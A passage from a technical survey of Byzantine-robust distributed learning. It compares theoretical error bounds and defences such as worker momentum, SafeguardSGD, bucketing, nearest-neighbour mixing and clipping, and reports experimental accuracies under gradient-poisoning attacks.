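The same paper compares two error bounds for the MNIST model. One uses the fitted pair G and B. The other assumes B = 0, so a single constant Ĝ² must bound the heterogeneity everywhere. The second error bound is so much larger that Allouah and colleagues call it vacuous for practical purposes.

The direction of this result is convincing, since no constant bound exists for some linear regression problems. Its size is partly due to the heuristic, which starts measuring heterogeneity far from where any sensible training run would begin. The convergence proof uses the dissimilarity inequality only at the parameters that training visits. A constant measured along a real run would make the older bound look better, perhaps a lot better, but the paper does not report one.

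### Whether real data are as bad as the worst case

The impossibility results show that, for any given G and B, some losses defeat every algorithm. A particular dataset with the same G and B may be much easier. This matters most when B comes from a general formula, such as the earlier one for convex losses. If the largest curvature of any worker's loss is 1,000 times the smallest curvature of the average loss, that formula gives B² = 1,999, and the breakdown point for the whole class is about 0.05%. A much smaller B may also fit the data, so this figure doesn't show that one bad worker in 2,000 can ruin the model.

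Linear regression is the clearest example of an easier class. Toso and colleagues object that the condition κB² < 1 treats B as fixed and possibly very large. In their setting, B² shrinks as batches grow, so a large enough batch meets the condition for any fixed κ, though a larger κ requires a larger batch. They conclude that training converges to a bounded error with any share of Byzantine workers below one half.

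This does not contradict the lower breakdown point. In linear regression, their assumption of equal input covariance gives every worker's expected loss the same curvature, which rules out indifferent workers and the mixture of curvatures 3 and 1/3. Rescaling the inputs doesn't always make the covariances equal, since an input that is always 0 stays 0 at any scale.

So the reply works well for workers who see similar inputs but disagree about the right answers. It is less useful for hospitals with different scanners or phones with different languages, where many workers may have no examples relevant to a given parameter. Even in the setting of Toso and colleagues, larger batches don't remove all the error, and their bound keeps a term of κ times the disagreement between the workers' true parameters. The example with sixteen workers at 0 and four at 4 has equal curvatures, so an error of this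 kind is unavoidable in that setting too.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) also connects B with curvature. It restates the breakdown limit of 1/(2 + B²) for quadratic losses, and offers an alternative bound on B² based on how similar the workers' Hessians are. A Hessian is the matrix of a loss's second derivatives, which describes the loss's curvature in every direction. An operator might learn more about the breakdown point by measuring that similarity than by measuring the spread at one setting of the parameters, which cannot separate G from B.

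### Lower bounds from 2024 to 2026

Newer results change the assumptions about honest workers or the algorithm. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, bound the largest offset of any honest worker instead of the mean squared offset. They prove that if every honest worker's full gradient lies within ξ of the honest average, the unavoidable squared gradient is of order (f/n)²ξ², and they give an algorithm that reaches this order.

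The factor f/n is squared because the limit on ξ rules out extreme outliers. In the hard case for G alone, each of the f unusual honest workers has a squared offset of G²(n − 2f)/f. With 100 workers, one of them Byzantine, this is 98 times the mean squared offset. A single honest worker then accounts for nearly all the disagreement, and the server can't tell it from an attacker. This case cannot arise if no honest worker is more than twice G from the average. Up to constants, the error is then 0.0004G² instead of 0.01G², which is 25 times smaller.

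The newer limit is lower whenever the Byzantine share, f/n, is less than (G/ξ)². Murata and colleagues measured ξ/G for several neural networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a realistic federated dataset, and found values of roughly 1 to 3. At a ratio of 3, the newer limit is lower for Byzantine shares up to 11%, and at a ratio of 2, up to 25%. They warn that one unusual worker can make the ratio much larger. If 19 workers have identical gradients and the twentieth differs, the ratio is about 4.4, and the newer limit is lower only up to a share of about 5%. A group of hospitals that includes one specialist clinic might have gradients like these.

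Tests with 20 workers fit the theory. As the number of attackers fell, the new algorithm's accuracy approached that of attack-free averaging faster than centred clipping's did. Centred clipping is an older defence whose guaranteed error is proportional to f/n.

Other recent bounds concern what can be guaranteed from κ alone. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two training problems with different optima and a robust aggregation rule that returns the same vector for both at every step. Any training method that relies on this rule produces the same model for both problems. The aggregation step may discard information contained in the original messages, so the result applies to methods that see only the rule's output.

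Ruan and colleagues extended this kind of result to (G,B)-dissimilarity. They construct a rule that makes the largest error its κ permits, always in a harmful direction, so that the server minimises a distorted loss. The final squared gradient is then of order κG²/(1 − κB²), which matches the upper bound for gradient descent. For one Byzantine worker among 20, the median's proven κ is about 80 times the lower limit for any rule, so an analysis based only on that κ cannot rule out a far larger error than the impossibility results require. The median may do better than the rule in the proof, but showing this would require using some property of the median other than its κ.

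The table lists these limits for the squared gradient, up to constant factors, where v is the noise variance of one worker's gradient.

| Source | Honest workers | Algorithms covered | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karimireddy and colleagues | Mean squared offset at most G² | Any | (f/n)G² |
| Allouah and colleagues | (G,B)-dissimilarity | Any | G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) |
| Murata and colleagues | Every offset at most ξ | Any | (f/n)²ξ² |
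| Ruan and colleagues | (G,B)-dissimilarity | Gradient descent with the worst rule for a given κ | κG²/(1 − κB²) |
| Ruan and colleagues | (0,B)-dissimilarity with sampling noise | The same, using only current gradients | κv/(1 − κB²) |

The limit in the last row is the only one an algorithm can avoid. Ruan and colleagues prove that momentum at the workers removes the lasting error caused by sampling noise, but not the error caused by heterogeneity.

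The first experiments used MNIST with 17 workers and no attackers. When the data was split nearly evenly across workers (a Dirichlet parameter of 10) and each batch held one example, four robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, and momentum closed most of the gap. When the split was very uneven (a parameter of 0.1) and batches held 64 examples, momentum made almost no difference, and a clear gap with plain averaging remained.

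The gap without attackers is consistent with the error described earlier that comes from tolerating f Byzantine workers out of n, a squared error of up to f/(n − f) times the spread. For four of 20 workers this factor is 1/4. When the four really are Byzantine, the minimum worst-case factor for any defence is 1/3, so the worst-case error without an attack is three quarters of that minimum.

Ruan and colleagues then ran tests with uneven data and single-example batches, in which four of the 17 workers were Byzantine. The attacks were flipped labels, reversed gradients and the small shift of Baruch and colleagues. Momentum reduced the error under every attack, but the error always stayed above that of averaging the honest workers alone. The result was the same for a larger network on CIFAR-10.

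## Defences that average out sampling noise

The worst-case squared error of a robust aggregation rule is proportional to the variance between honest workers' gradients, so reducing that variance limits what an attacker can do. Sampling noise is the easiest part of the variance to reduce, because independent noise partly cancels in an average. A worker can average its gradients over more examples at each step, or over successive steps.

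### Larger batches

Averaging over a batch of b examples divides the noise variance by b, but takes b times as much computation as a single example. With a fixed amount of computation, workers that double their batch size can send only half as many gradients, so the model gets half as many updates. Beyond some batch size, the missing updates hurt training more than the cleaner gradients help.

Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out where this point lies for i.i.d. data. They started from an upper bound on the average squared gradient during training with a robust rule. With a fixed budget, the bound depends on the batch size as

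constant + P/√b + Q·b.

The middle term comes from Byzantine workers exploiting the noise, and the last term from having fewer updates. The sum is smallest at a batch size of b = (P/2Q)^(2/3), which grows with the share of Byzantine workers. Doubling the noise variance raises it by 59%, and doubling the budget raises it by 26%.

Without Byzantine workers, the formula gives a best batch size of zero. Yang and colleagues warn against taking this literally, since tiny batches require many more messages and leave GPUs partly idle. Because the formula minimises an upper bound, it is a better guide to the direction in which the best batch size changes than to its exact value, and their experiments confirmed that direction.

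Very large batches can also lower accuracy even without an attack. To counter this, Yang and colleagues rescale the aggregated vector to length 1 before each update, so that only the learning rate determines how far the model moves. Their method did about as well as existing ones when faulty workers flipped bits, and better under deliberate attacks.

### Momentum at the workers

Workers compute a new gradient at every step anyway, so averaging over steps needs no extra gradient computations. In their 2020 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues proposed that each worker send the running sum

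Mₜ = gₜ + μgₜ₋₁ + μ²gₜ₋₂ + …

where the momentum factor μ lies between 0 and 1. Training programs usually apply momentum at the server, after aggregation. With plain averaging the location makes no difference, because the average of the workers' sums equals the sum of the averages. This isn't true of the median, Krum or Bulyan.

Suppose the true gradient stays at m and each step adds independent noise with variance v. After many steps:

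1. The expected sum is m(1 + μ + μ² + …) = m/(1 − μ), and its squared length is ‖m‖²/(1 − μ)².
2. The noise variance is v(1 + μ² + μ⁴ + …) = v/(1 − μ²), because independent noise adds up without cross terms.
3. Dividing the noise variance by the squared length gives (v/‖m‖²) · (1 − μ)/(1 + μ).

The variance-norm ratio therefore falls to 1/19 of its original value for μ = 0.9 and to 1/199 for μ = 0.99. Without momentum, a worker would need batches 19 or 199 times as large for the same reduction. The reduction builds up over many steps. With μ = 0.99, the ratio falls to about 1/10 of its original value after ten steps and 1/92 after 100.

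The median shows why it matters whether the server or the workers apply momentum. In the earlier calculation with normal noise, 12 attackers among 51 workers shifted the median by 0.39 standard deviations. If the server adds up medians with μ = 0.9, the shift and the signal both grow tenfold, so their ratio is unchanged. If the workers add up their gradients first, the signal still grows tenfold, but the standard deviation of the honest values grows only 2.3-fold. The shift grows in proportion to that standard deviation, so relative to the signal it is 4.4 times smaller, or 14 times smaller with μ = 0.99.

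### When the gradient changes direction

Momentum helps less when the true gradient changes from step to step. If every gradient has the same length but is perpendicular to all earlier ones, signal and noise grow by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change. If the gradient reverses at every step, most of the signal cancels and the ratio rises by a factor of (1 + μ)/(1 − μ), which is 19 for μ = 0.9.

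El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure this effect with a quantity they call straightness:

sₜ = 2 Σ μᵗ⁻ᵘ (mₜ · mᵤ), summed over all earlier steps u,

where mₜ is the true gradient at step t. Straightness is positive when the current gradient points roughly the same way as recent ones. In their experiments it was positive and rising for about a dozen steps, then swung between positive and negative values. They compare the model to a particle rolling down a valley. Momentum builds up while the valley is straight, but near the bottom it can carry the particle up the other side, where the new gradients oppose the old ones.

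A smaller learning rate helps because the parameters move less between steps, so successive gradients are more alike. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend setting μ as high and the learning rate as low as possible without harming training when there is no attack. They also suggest switching back to server momentum whenever worker momentum would raise the ratio. This would be difficult in practice because the condition for switching depends on the true gradient, which the server doesn't have.

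### Accuracy under attack

The 2020 experiments used μ = 0.9 on MNIST and μ = 0.99 on CIFAR-10. With 24 of 51 workers sending the small shift on MNIST, moving momentum from the server to the workers raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with the median, it raised accuracy under attack by up to 50 points. With 12 attackers on MNIST, the small shift lowered accuracy by about 15 points under server momentum, but by only about one point when the server used Bulyan and the workers applied momentum.

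Unlike the other defences, Krum did not reliably benefit from momentum under inner-product manipulation when almost half the workers were Byzantine. This is probably because the attackers all send the same false gradient. With 11 attackers among 25 workers, Krum scores each gradient on its 12 nearest neighbours, and ten of a false gradient's neighbours are copies at distance zero. By the earlier distance calculation, with ε = 0.1, Krum selects the false gradient unless the variance-norm ratio is below about 0.11, and momentum may not have lowered it that far. With momentum, the median gained 15 to 25 points against the same attack on MNIST with 24 of 51 workers Byzantine.

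These gains did not come from restoring the old guarantees. Half of the 400 attacked runs described earlier used worker momentum, and almost none of their steps met Krum's condition.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved a more useful guarantee. For i.i.d. data and any Byzantine share below one half, training with worker momentum and a suitable robust rule can reach an arbitrarily small gradient if it runs for long enough. A higher μ brings honest workers' momentum vectors closer together, but it also makes their average lag further behind the current gradient, because old gradients get more weight. The proof balances these effects by setting μ = √(1 − 24γL), where γ is the learning rate and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. If γL is 0.001, for example, μ is about 0.988. Longer runs use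 a smaller learning rate, so μ is closer to 1.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the idea in 7,560 runs with four attacks. With five Byzantine workers and μ = 0.99, every rule that met their definition of robustness came close to the accuracy without an attack, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without momentum, the small shift still did damage. With centred clipping, however, μ = 0.99 clearly reduced the harm from the small shift but made flipped labels much more damaging.

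Worker momentum also requires each worker to store a vector as large as the model between steps. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, consider this a poor fit for devices that take part only occasionally. They keep momentum at the server and use Yurii Nesterov's form, which gives the newest gradient more weight. In one of their tests on i.i.d. CIFAR-10 data, 12 of 40 workers sent reversed gradients and the server used Krum. The table shows how long each method took to reach 52% accuracy.

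| Method | Steps to 52% accuracy |
|---|---|
| No momentum | not reached in 6,000 |
| Ordinary momentum at the server | not reached in 6,000 |
| Ordinary momentum at the workers | about 3,600 |
| Nesterov momentum at the server | about 2,340 |

The second and third rows support moving ordinary momentum to the workers. The last row is harder to interpret because the settings chosen for Nesterov momentum gave it twice the effective step size of ordinary server momentum. Xu and colleagues also prove that their method gets its resilience from the aggregation rule and cannot lower the error floor that the rule sets. The method's main benefit is faster training.

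### Variance reduction and double momentum

Variance reduction corrects old gradients for the movement of the model, which removes most of the lag that momentum causes. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, use a version in which each worker computes its new batch's gradient twice, at the current parameters θₜ and at the previous ones. It then updates its estimate c:

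cₜ = gₜ(θₜ) + (1 − w) · (cₜ₋₁ − gₜ(θₜ₋₁)),

where w is a small weight that plays the role of 1 − μ.

Suppose w = 0.1, the true gradient has just fallen from 10 to 9, and the old estimate was exactly 10. By chance, the new batch's gradients are 2 too high, at 12 for the old parameters and 11 for the new ones. Ordinary momentum, written as an average, gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 11 = 10.1. The corrected estimate is 11 + 0.9 × (10 − 12) = 9.2, much closer to 9. Most of the batch's error cancels because it appears in both gradients. With smaller steps, the two errors match more closely, so the operator can lower w further and the noise fades.

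The correction requires a second gradient computation at every step, and it requires every example's gradient to change smoothly with the parameters. Older variance-reduction methods either compute a full gradient from time to time or need memory that grows with the number of training examples, so they take a lot of computation or memory on large datasets.

In return, Li and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length ε grows as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε⁴ for their method without the correction. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of steps by eight rather than 16. Both results apply only down to an error floor that depends on heterogeneity.

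Both methods also use double momentum, in which a worker averages its estimates over time and then averages the result again. For w = 0.1, one average reduces the noise variance to 1/19 of its original value and two reduce it to about 1/38, but the second average also doubles the mean age of the gradients from 9 steps to 18. A single average with w = 0.05 has almost the same effect, reducing the variance to 1/39 with a mean age of 19 steps.

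Double momentum has a more distinctive benefit when workers compress their messages by sending only the largest entries of the change in their estimates. It makes this change smoother, so one of the error terms caused by compression shrinks with w⁴ instead of w².

Li and colleagues tested both methods on a small classification task with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine. The workers sent a tenth of the entries at each step. The version with variance reduction kept the variance of honest messages low even after training had converged. Double momentum alone had about the same variance as an older variance-reduction method that sometimes computes full gradients. Under four attacks, both new methods lowered the loss faster than the three older methods tested.

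### Detecting a steady bias

A server can also use past gradients to identify attackers. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* introduced SafeguardSGD, which works as follows:

1. The server adds up each worker's gradients over a window of steps.
2. It chooses a reference worker whose sum lies within a set distance of more than half of the workers' sums.
3. It removes every worker whose sum lies more than twice that distance from the reference.
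4. It averages the current gradients of the remaining workers and updates the model.

The method works because, as described earlier, a steady bias adds up faster than noise. After t steps, the sums of two honest workers lie about √(2vt) apart. If an attacker sends the true gradient plus a shift of z standard deviations in every coordinate, its sum lies about √(vt + z²vt²) from an honest one. Dividing the second distance by the first gives

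√((1 + z²t)/2).

For z = 0.3, this is only 0.74 after one step, but after 100 steps it is 2.2, and the attacker stands out.

The experiment closely matched this calculation. Ten workers, four of them Byzantine, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the attackers used a shift of 0.3 standard deviations. At step 100, honest workers' sums were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while each malicious worker's sum was at least 12.5 from any honest worker's. Multiplying 5.8, the middle of the honest range, by 2.2 gives a predicted distance of about 13 between honest and malicious sums. SafeguardSGD removed all four attackers within 150 steps.

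The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where training on the honest gradients alone reached 91.7%. Krum faced only three attackers, the most it can handle among ten workers.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 22.4% |
| False labels | 92.4% | 31.9% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Gradients 1,000 steps old | 91.4% | 29.4% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
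| Reversed gradients at 0.6 times their length | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 28.7% |

SafeguardSGD removed no workers that trained on false labels or sent old gradients, but those gradients did little harm in a plain average. The last attack, designed to stay just below the detection threshold, also went undetected and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When the attackers raised the factor from 0.6 to 0.7, the server caught some of them and accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered. An attacker who knows the threshold can therefore still do harm, but much less than against a rule without memory.

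The length of the window also matters. An older filter added up gradients over the whole run, so attackers could behave honestly for most of it and then use up the total deviation the filter allowed all at once. When four of ten workers multiplied their gradients by −5 early in training, the model diverged within one pass through the data, before the filter would have caught them. SafeguardSGD limits this by using two windows, which were one and six passes long in the experiments. The server can also readmit all workers at the end of each long window, so a machine that failed temporarily can rejoin.

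### Why unequal data remains a problem

All these methods assume that a worker's error changes from batch to batch, but the offset that comes from the worker's own data stays the same. If worker i's full gradient is m + aᵢ at every step, its momentum sum contains m/(1 − μ) and aᵢ/(1 − μ). Momentum scales the signal m and the offset aᵢ by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

The table shows this for the earlier case of four workers with full gradients of 1, 1, 3 and 3 and batches of one example. All values are relative to the squared length of the average gradient.

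| Momentum factor μ | Sampling noise | Heterogeneity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Variance reduction has the same limit. It brings each worker's estimate closer to that worker's full gradient, which still includes the offset. Removing the offset requires averaging across workers.

The convergence proofs also separate noise from heterogeneity. Bolatov and colleagues analysed worker momentum with updates of fixed length. In their bound on the gradient's length after K steps, the main term for attackers exploiting noise is 4κσ/(K + 1)^(1/4), where σ is the noise's standard deviation and κ is their distance-based robustness coefficient. This term shrinks to a tenth of its initial size after 10,000 steps, while the heterogeneity term stays at 4κG. Li and colleagues' bounds on the squared gradient also keep a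 fixed term, 32κG², with or without variance reduction.

Momentum can make heterogeneity worse near the optimum. The average gradient there is small and may keep changing direction, so it partly cancels when momentum sums gradients over many steps. But a worker's offset from that average may stay almost constant, so it keeps building up.

Unequal data makes workers' momentum vectors drift apart, which Xu and colleagues argue can break robust aggregation. But when the gradient is steady, the signal grows as fast as the distances between the vectors. Moving momentum to the server avoids the problem near the optimum, but the aggregation rule then receives gradients with all their sampling noise and the same offsets from unequal data.

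A more serious problem with filters based on history is that they may remove honest workers. Suppose a hospital's unusual patients give its gradient a constant offset of length 0.3√v, where √v is the noise's standard deviation. The sum of its gradients then drifts away from the other workers' sums about as fast as the sum of an attacker using a shift of the same length, and the server may remove the hospital along with its data. The proof for SafeguardSGD rules this out by assuming that all honest workers have the same expected gradient. An operator could raise the threshold to keep the hospital, but an attacker could then send an equally large shift at every step without being caught.

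## Defences that mix or clip gradients across workers

To reduce the offsets that momentum does not remove, the server can average gradients from different workers before it looks for outliers. It can instead leave the offsets and limit how much any one gradient changes the result.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a step that can precede any robust rule:

1. The server shuffles the n gradients at random.
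2. It splits them into groups of s and averages each group.
3. It applies the median, Krum or another robust rule to the group averages.

Suppose 12 honest workers send +1 and eight send −1. The average is 0.2, but the median is +1. If the server pairs the workers at random and averages each pair, about five of the ten pairs contain opposite gradients and average to 0. The median of the ten averages is 0 in 92% of shuffles, and in those shuffles its distance from the true average falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

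In general, bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s, but it also lets each Byzantine worker corrupt a whole group. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and s = 2, the server forms 12 pairs and one group of a single worker. Up to five of the 13 groups then contain a false gradient, so the contaminated share rises from 20% to as much as 38%. This worst case occurs in about 63% of shuffles. In the rest, some Byzantine workers share a group, so fewer groups are contaminated.

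The rule applied after bucketing has to tolerate the higher Byzantine share. In the analysis by Karimireddy and colleagues, the limit is one half for the two medians and one quarter for Krum. With 20% Byzantine workers, those limits allow buckets of two for the medians but no bucketing for Krum. They still used buckets of two with Krum, and it helped. The table shows accuracy with s = 2 in their two earlier MNIST tests on unequal data, with the gain over the same rule without bucketing in brackets.

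| Aggregation rule | No attackers, imbalanced classes | Mimic attack, 5 of 25 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 93.3% (+3.4) | 53.2% (+15.8) |
| Median | 95.6% (+15.2) | 78.6% (+14.3) |
| Geometric median | 97.3% (+14.7) | 91.2% (+12.2) |
| Plain average | 98.7% | 92.7% |

Plain averaging still did best, but it has no protection against enormous vectors. Wang and colleagues tested such an attack on MNIST with 20 clients, using inner-product manipulation with false gradients longer than the honest ones. Rules with bucketing failed with more than four attackers, while the same rules without bucketing could handle at least six. Bucketing the clients in pairs produces ten groups, and five attackers can corrupt half of them.

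### Nearest-neighbour mixing

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the spread only on average over shuffles. In the example above, 8% of shuffles give a median of 0.5 or 1 instead of 0. The risk of a bad shuffle remains even if every worker computes its full gradient.

Their alternative has no random step. The server replaces each gradient gᵢ with yᵢ, the average of the n − f gradients closest to it, including gᵢ itself. It then applies a robust rule to the n averages. This lowers the robustness coefficient κ for the following reasons:

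1. The n − f neighbours of an honest gradient gᵢ differ from the n − f honest gradients in at most f places, where a Byzantine gradient has displaced an honest one.
2. A Byzantine neighbour is no farther from gᵢ than the honest gradient it displaced. Each swap therefore changes the sum by at most twice the distance between gᵢ and that honest gradient.
3. The server divides the sum by n − f. Averaged over the honest workers, the squared distance between yᵢ and the honest average is then at most 8f/(n − f) times the spread.
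4. Adding the robust rule's own error gives a new coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

If κ is moderate, the new coefficient is of order f/n, the same order as the lower limit for any rule. The median's proven coefficient falls from 4.5 to 2.3 with one Byzantine worker among 20, and from 4.0 to 0.2 with one among 200. But Wang and colleagues note that the formula gives an improvement only if the Byzantine share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth.

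Experiments show gains well above that share. Allouah and colleagues trained an MNIST model with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, on a very uneven Dirichlet split (α = 0.1). They ran five attacks and tuned the strength of two of them, the small shift and inner-product manipulation. For each method, the table gives the highest accuracy reached in 800 steps under the most damaging attack. Without an attack, the model reached 98.0%.

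| Aggregation rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing did not always help. Under the small shift, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. The number of attackers also put bucketing at a disadvantage, because averaging gradients in pairs would give nine averages, and attackers could corrupt four of them.

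The CIFAR-10 tests used fewer attackers, two of 17 workers, and split the data more evenly among them. At α = 1, the small shift kept bucketing with either median near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. At α = 10, bucketing stayed at 10% with the median and barely reached 30% with the geometric median. Mixing did much better at both values of α, and clearly better at α = 10. Flipping labels was a weaker attack, and every method could still train.

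Mixing also fails when data differs greatly between workers. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST tests with 30% attackers, mixing helped most rules when up to 60% of the data was sorted by label, but the rules failed above 80%. As honest gradients move apart, more of each one's nearest neighbours are Byzantine.

### Centred clipping

Centred clipping limits each gradient's distance from a reference point v, usually the server's previous aggregated momentum. The output is

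v + (1/n) · Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖),

where τ is the clipping radius. A gradient within distance τ of v counts in full, and the server pulls any other gradient back to that distance. A single worker can therefore move the output by at most τ/n.

On the imbalanced MNIST data, centred clipping reached 98.8%, the same as plain averaging. Under the mimic attack on unequal data it reached 91.5%, about a point less than averaging. It kept its accuracy because it never discards a worker, so workers with rare digits still contribute. Karimireddy and colleagues also used a fairly large radius, 10/(1 − μ) for a momentum factor μ, or 100 when μ is 0.9, and centred clipping is the same as plain averaging when no gradient lies outside the radius.

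The right radius depends on the spread. If it is too small, the server clips honest gradients, and if it is too large, attackers gain influence. Wang and colleagues derive the value

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (‖v − ḡ‖² + spread),

where δ is the Byzantine share and ḡ is the honest average. With 20% Byzantine workers and a perfect reference point, τ is twice the square root of the spread. The attackers can then shift the output by at most 0.4 times that square root. A poor reference point requires a larger radius, which gives them more room. The server knows neither ḡ nor the spread, and Karimireddy and colleagues left automatic tuning as an open problem. Wang and colleagues estimate both values from medians of the received gradients.

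They also prove that centred clipping has a lasting bias when workers' data differs, because even a very large vector still contributes a length of τ after clipping. If the attackers are few enough and all push in the same direction, the squared bias is f/(n − 2f) times the spread. That equals the lower limit on κ, so no rule has a better worst-case guarantee. But clipping makes this error even when the false vectors are easy to spot.

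Wang and colleagues' rule gives no weight to vectors beyond the radius. They compared it with a rule based on the Huber loss, which they show is equivalent to centred clipping. The table gives the lowest accuracy across six attacks on MNIST, with six attackers among 20 clients.

| Aggregation rule | 50% of data sorted | 60% sorted | 70% sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight beyond the radius | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
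| Median | 86.8% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 33.6% | 10.3% |
| Huber | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

On CIFAR-10, with 40% of the data sorted and four attackers among 25 clients, the lowest accuracies were 68.2% for the new rule, 53.3% for the geometric median and 42.2% for Huber. None of the six attacks was designed to exploit a cutoff at the radius. The cutoff could also harm honest workers. A hospital just outside the radius loses all its influence, whereas clipping would only reduce it.

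Centred clipping has failed against attacks designed for it. According to *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, the defence had looked strong partly because earlier attacks targeted the current honest average, while the server clips around an older reference point. Clipping limits only the distance from that point, not the direction, so an attacker who can estimate the point can avoid being clipped. The resulting attacks lowered image classification accuracy by up to 33% and worked on both i.i.d. and unequal data. To make the reference point harder to predict, the paper proposes that the server group clients by their similarity to it, then clip one group at a time and update the point after each. This version withstood the new attack, but only in tests by the researchers who designed both.

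### Adaptive clipping by length

Ordinary gradient clipping uses a fixed length limit C and no reference point. Many tests of robust rules included it without explaining why it helped. In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove that a fixed limit breaks the guarantee that κ provides. For example, if all honest gradients are identical and have length 2C, the spread is zero, so a robust rule must return that gradient exactly. After clipping, it returns a gradient half as long.

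Adaptive robust clipping sets the clipping limit from the gradients it receives. The server sorts them by length and shortens the k longest, where k = ⌊2f(n − f)/n⌋, to the length of the next longest. With n = 17 workers, f = 4 of them Byzantine, k is 6. Because k is always at least f, the limit never exceeds the length of the longest honest gradient.

The method raises the proven κ by 2f/(n − 2f), which can triple it, but accuracy still improved. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks on CIFAR-10, with one attacker among 17 workers. All the rules also used nearest-neighbour mixing. Without an attack, accuracy was 76.5% at α = 0.2 and 70.0% at α = 0.075.

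| Rule, with mixing | α = 0.2, no clipping | α = 0.2, adaptive clipping | α = 0.075, no clipping | α = 0.075, adaptive clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

On MNIST, with ten honest workers and one attacker, adding clipping to mixing made little difference for α of 0.5 or more. At α = 0.1, it raised the lowest accuracy of the trimmed mean and the geometric median from under 65% to almost 98%. In the most extreme split, mixing alone failed against the single attacker, with a lowest accuracy of about 15%, and adding clipping raised this to over 85%.

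Allouah and colleagues attribute the gain to a good starting point. If honest gradients are small at first, the clipping limit is small too, and attackers cannot quickly make the model much worse. When the starting parameters were five times as large as usual, clipping no longer helped, but training then failed even without attackers.

They also prove that when the initial gradients are small, clipping can beat the general lower bound on error, which allows any starting point. But the constants in the proof are too large to explain the experiments. The proof guarantees that clipping halves the error only when the Byzantine share is within about 0.1% of the breakdown point.

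### Trusted data, shared data and clusters

A server with clean data of its own can compute a gradient that no attacker has touched. FLTrust, an earlier defence, gives each client a weight based on the cosine similarity between its update and the server's. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, instead pull each update g towards a reference direction r. The basic form of their method replaces g with

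(1 − λ)g + λ(‖g‖/‖r‖)r, where λ = c(1 − cosine similarity of g and r).

With c = 0.5, the method keeps half the weight of an update perpendicular to r and reverses an update that points the opposite way. The version for Byzantine clients computes r from a small, vetted dataset on the server and also rescales the updates. Xiao and colleagues report that it withstands very uneven data and high proportions of attackers better than FLTrust and the geometric median.

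These defences assume that the server's data is representative of all the workers' data. If the server has no cases of a rare disease, it will pull a specialist hospital's update towards a model that does not account for the disease. Tripathi and colleagues think this assumption is often impractical for phones, where the server has no labelled data and collecting some would undermine the privacy federated learning is meant to provide.

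An operator who is free to copy the data can instead give several workers the same batch and use the gradient that most of them return. Tolerating f Byzantine workers this way takes 2f + 1 workers per batch, so tolerating two multiplies the computation by five.

A weaker condition, 2f-redundancy, requires that any n − 2f honest workers have the same best model as all the honest workers together. It rules out the earlier example in which four honest workers favoured θ = 4 and twelve favoured θ = 0. The guarantees that Allouah and colleagues cite for this condition also require strongly convex losses, which most neural networks don't have.

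Clustering methods sort workers into groups with similar gradients, so that the spread within each group is smaller. They assume that workers' data falls into a few groups and that honest workers make up most of each one. Suppose 25 workers form five clusters of five. Three attackers are 12% of the total, but if they all join the same cluster, they outnumber its two honest members.

### Misjudging the number of Byzantine workers

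Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied what happens when the server uses an estimate f̂ in place of the true number f. If f̂ is too low, the error can be unlimited. If it is high enough, the best possible worst-case squared error is of order

f̂/(n − f − f̂) × spread.

With 16 workers, four of them Byzantine, the factor is 0.5 for a correct estimate and 1.4 for an estimate of seven.

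Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The attackers sent random noise.

| Actual attackers | Estimate f̂ | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.5% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6% | 74.2% | 75.8% |
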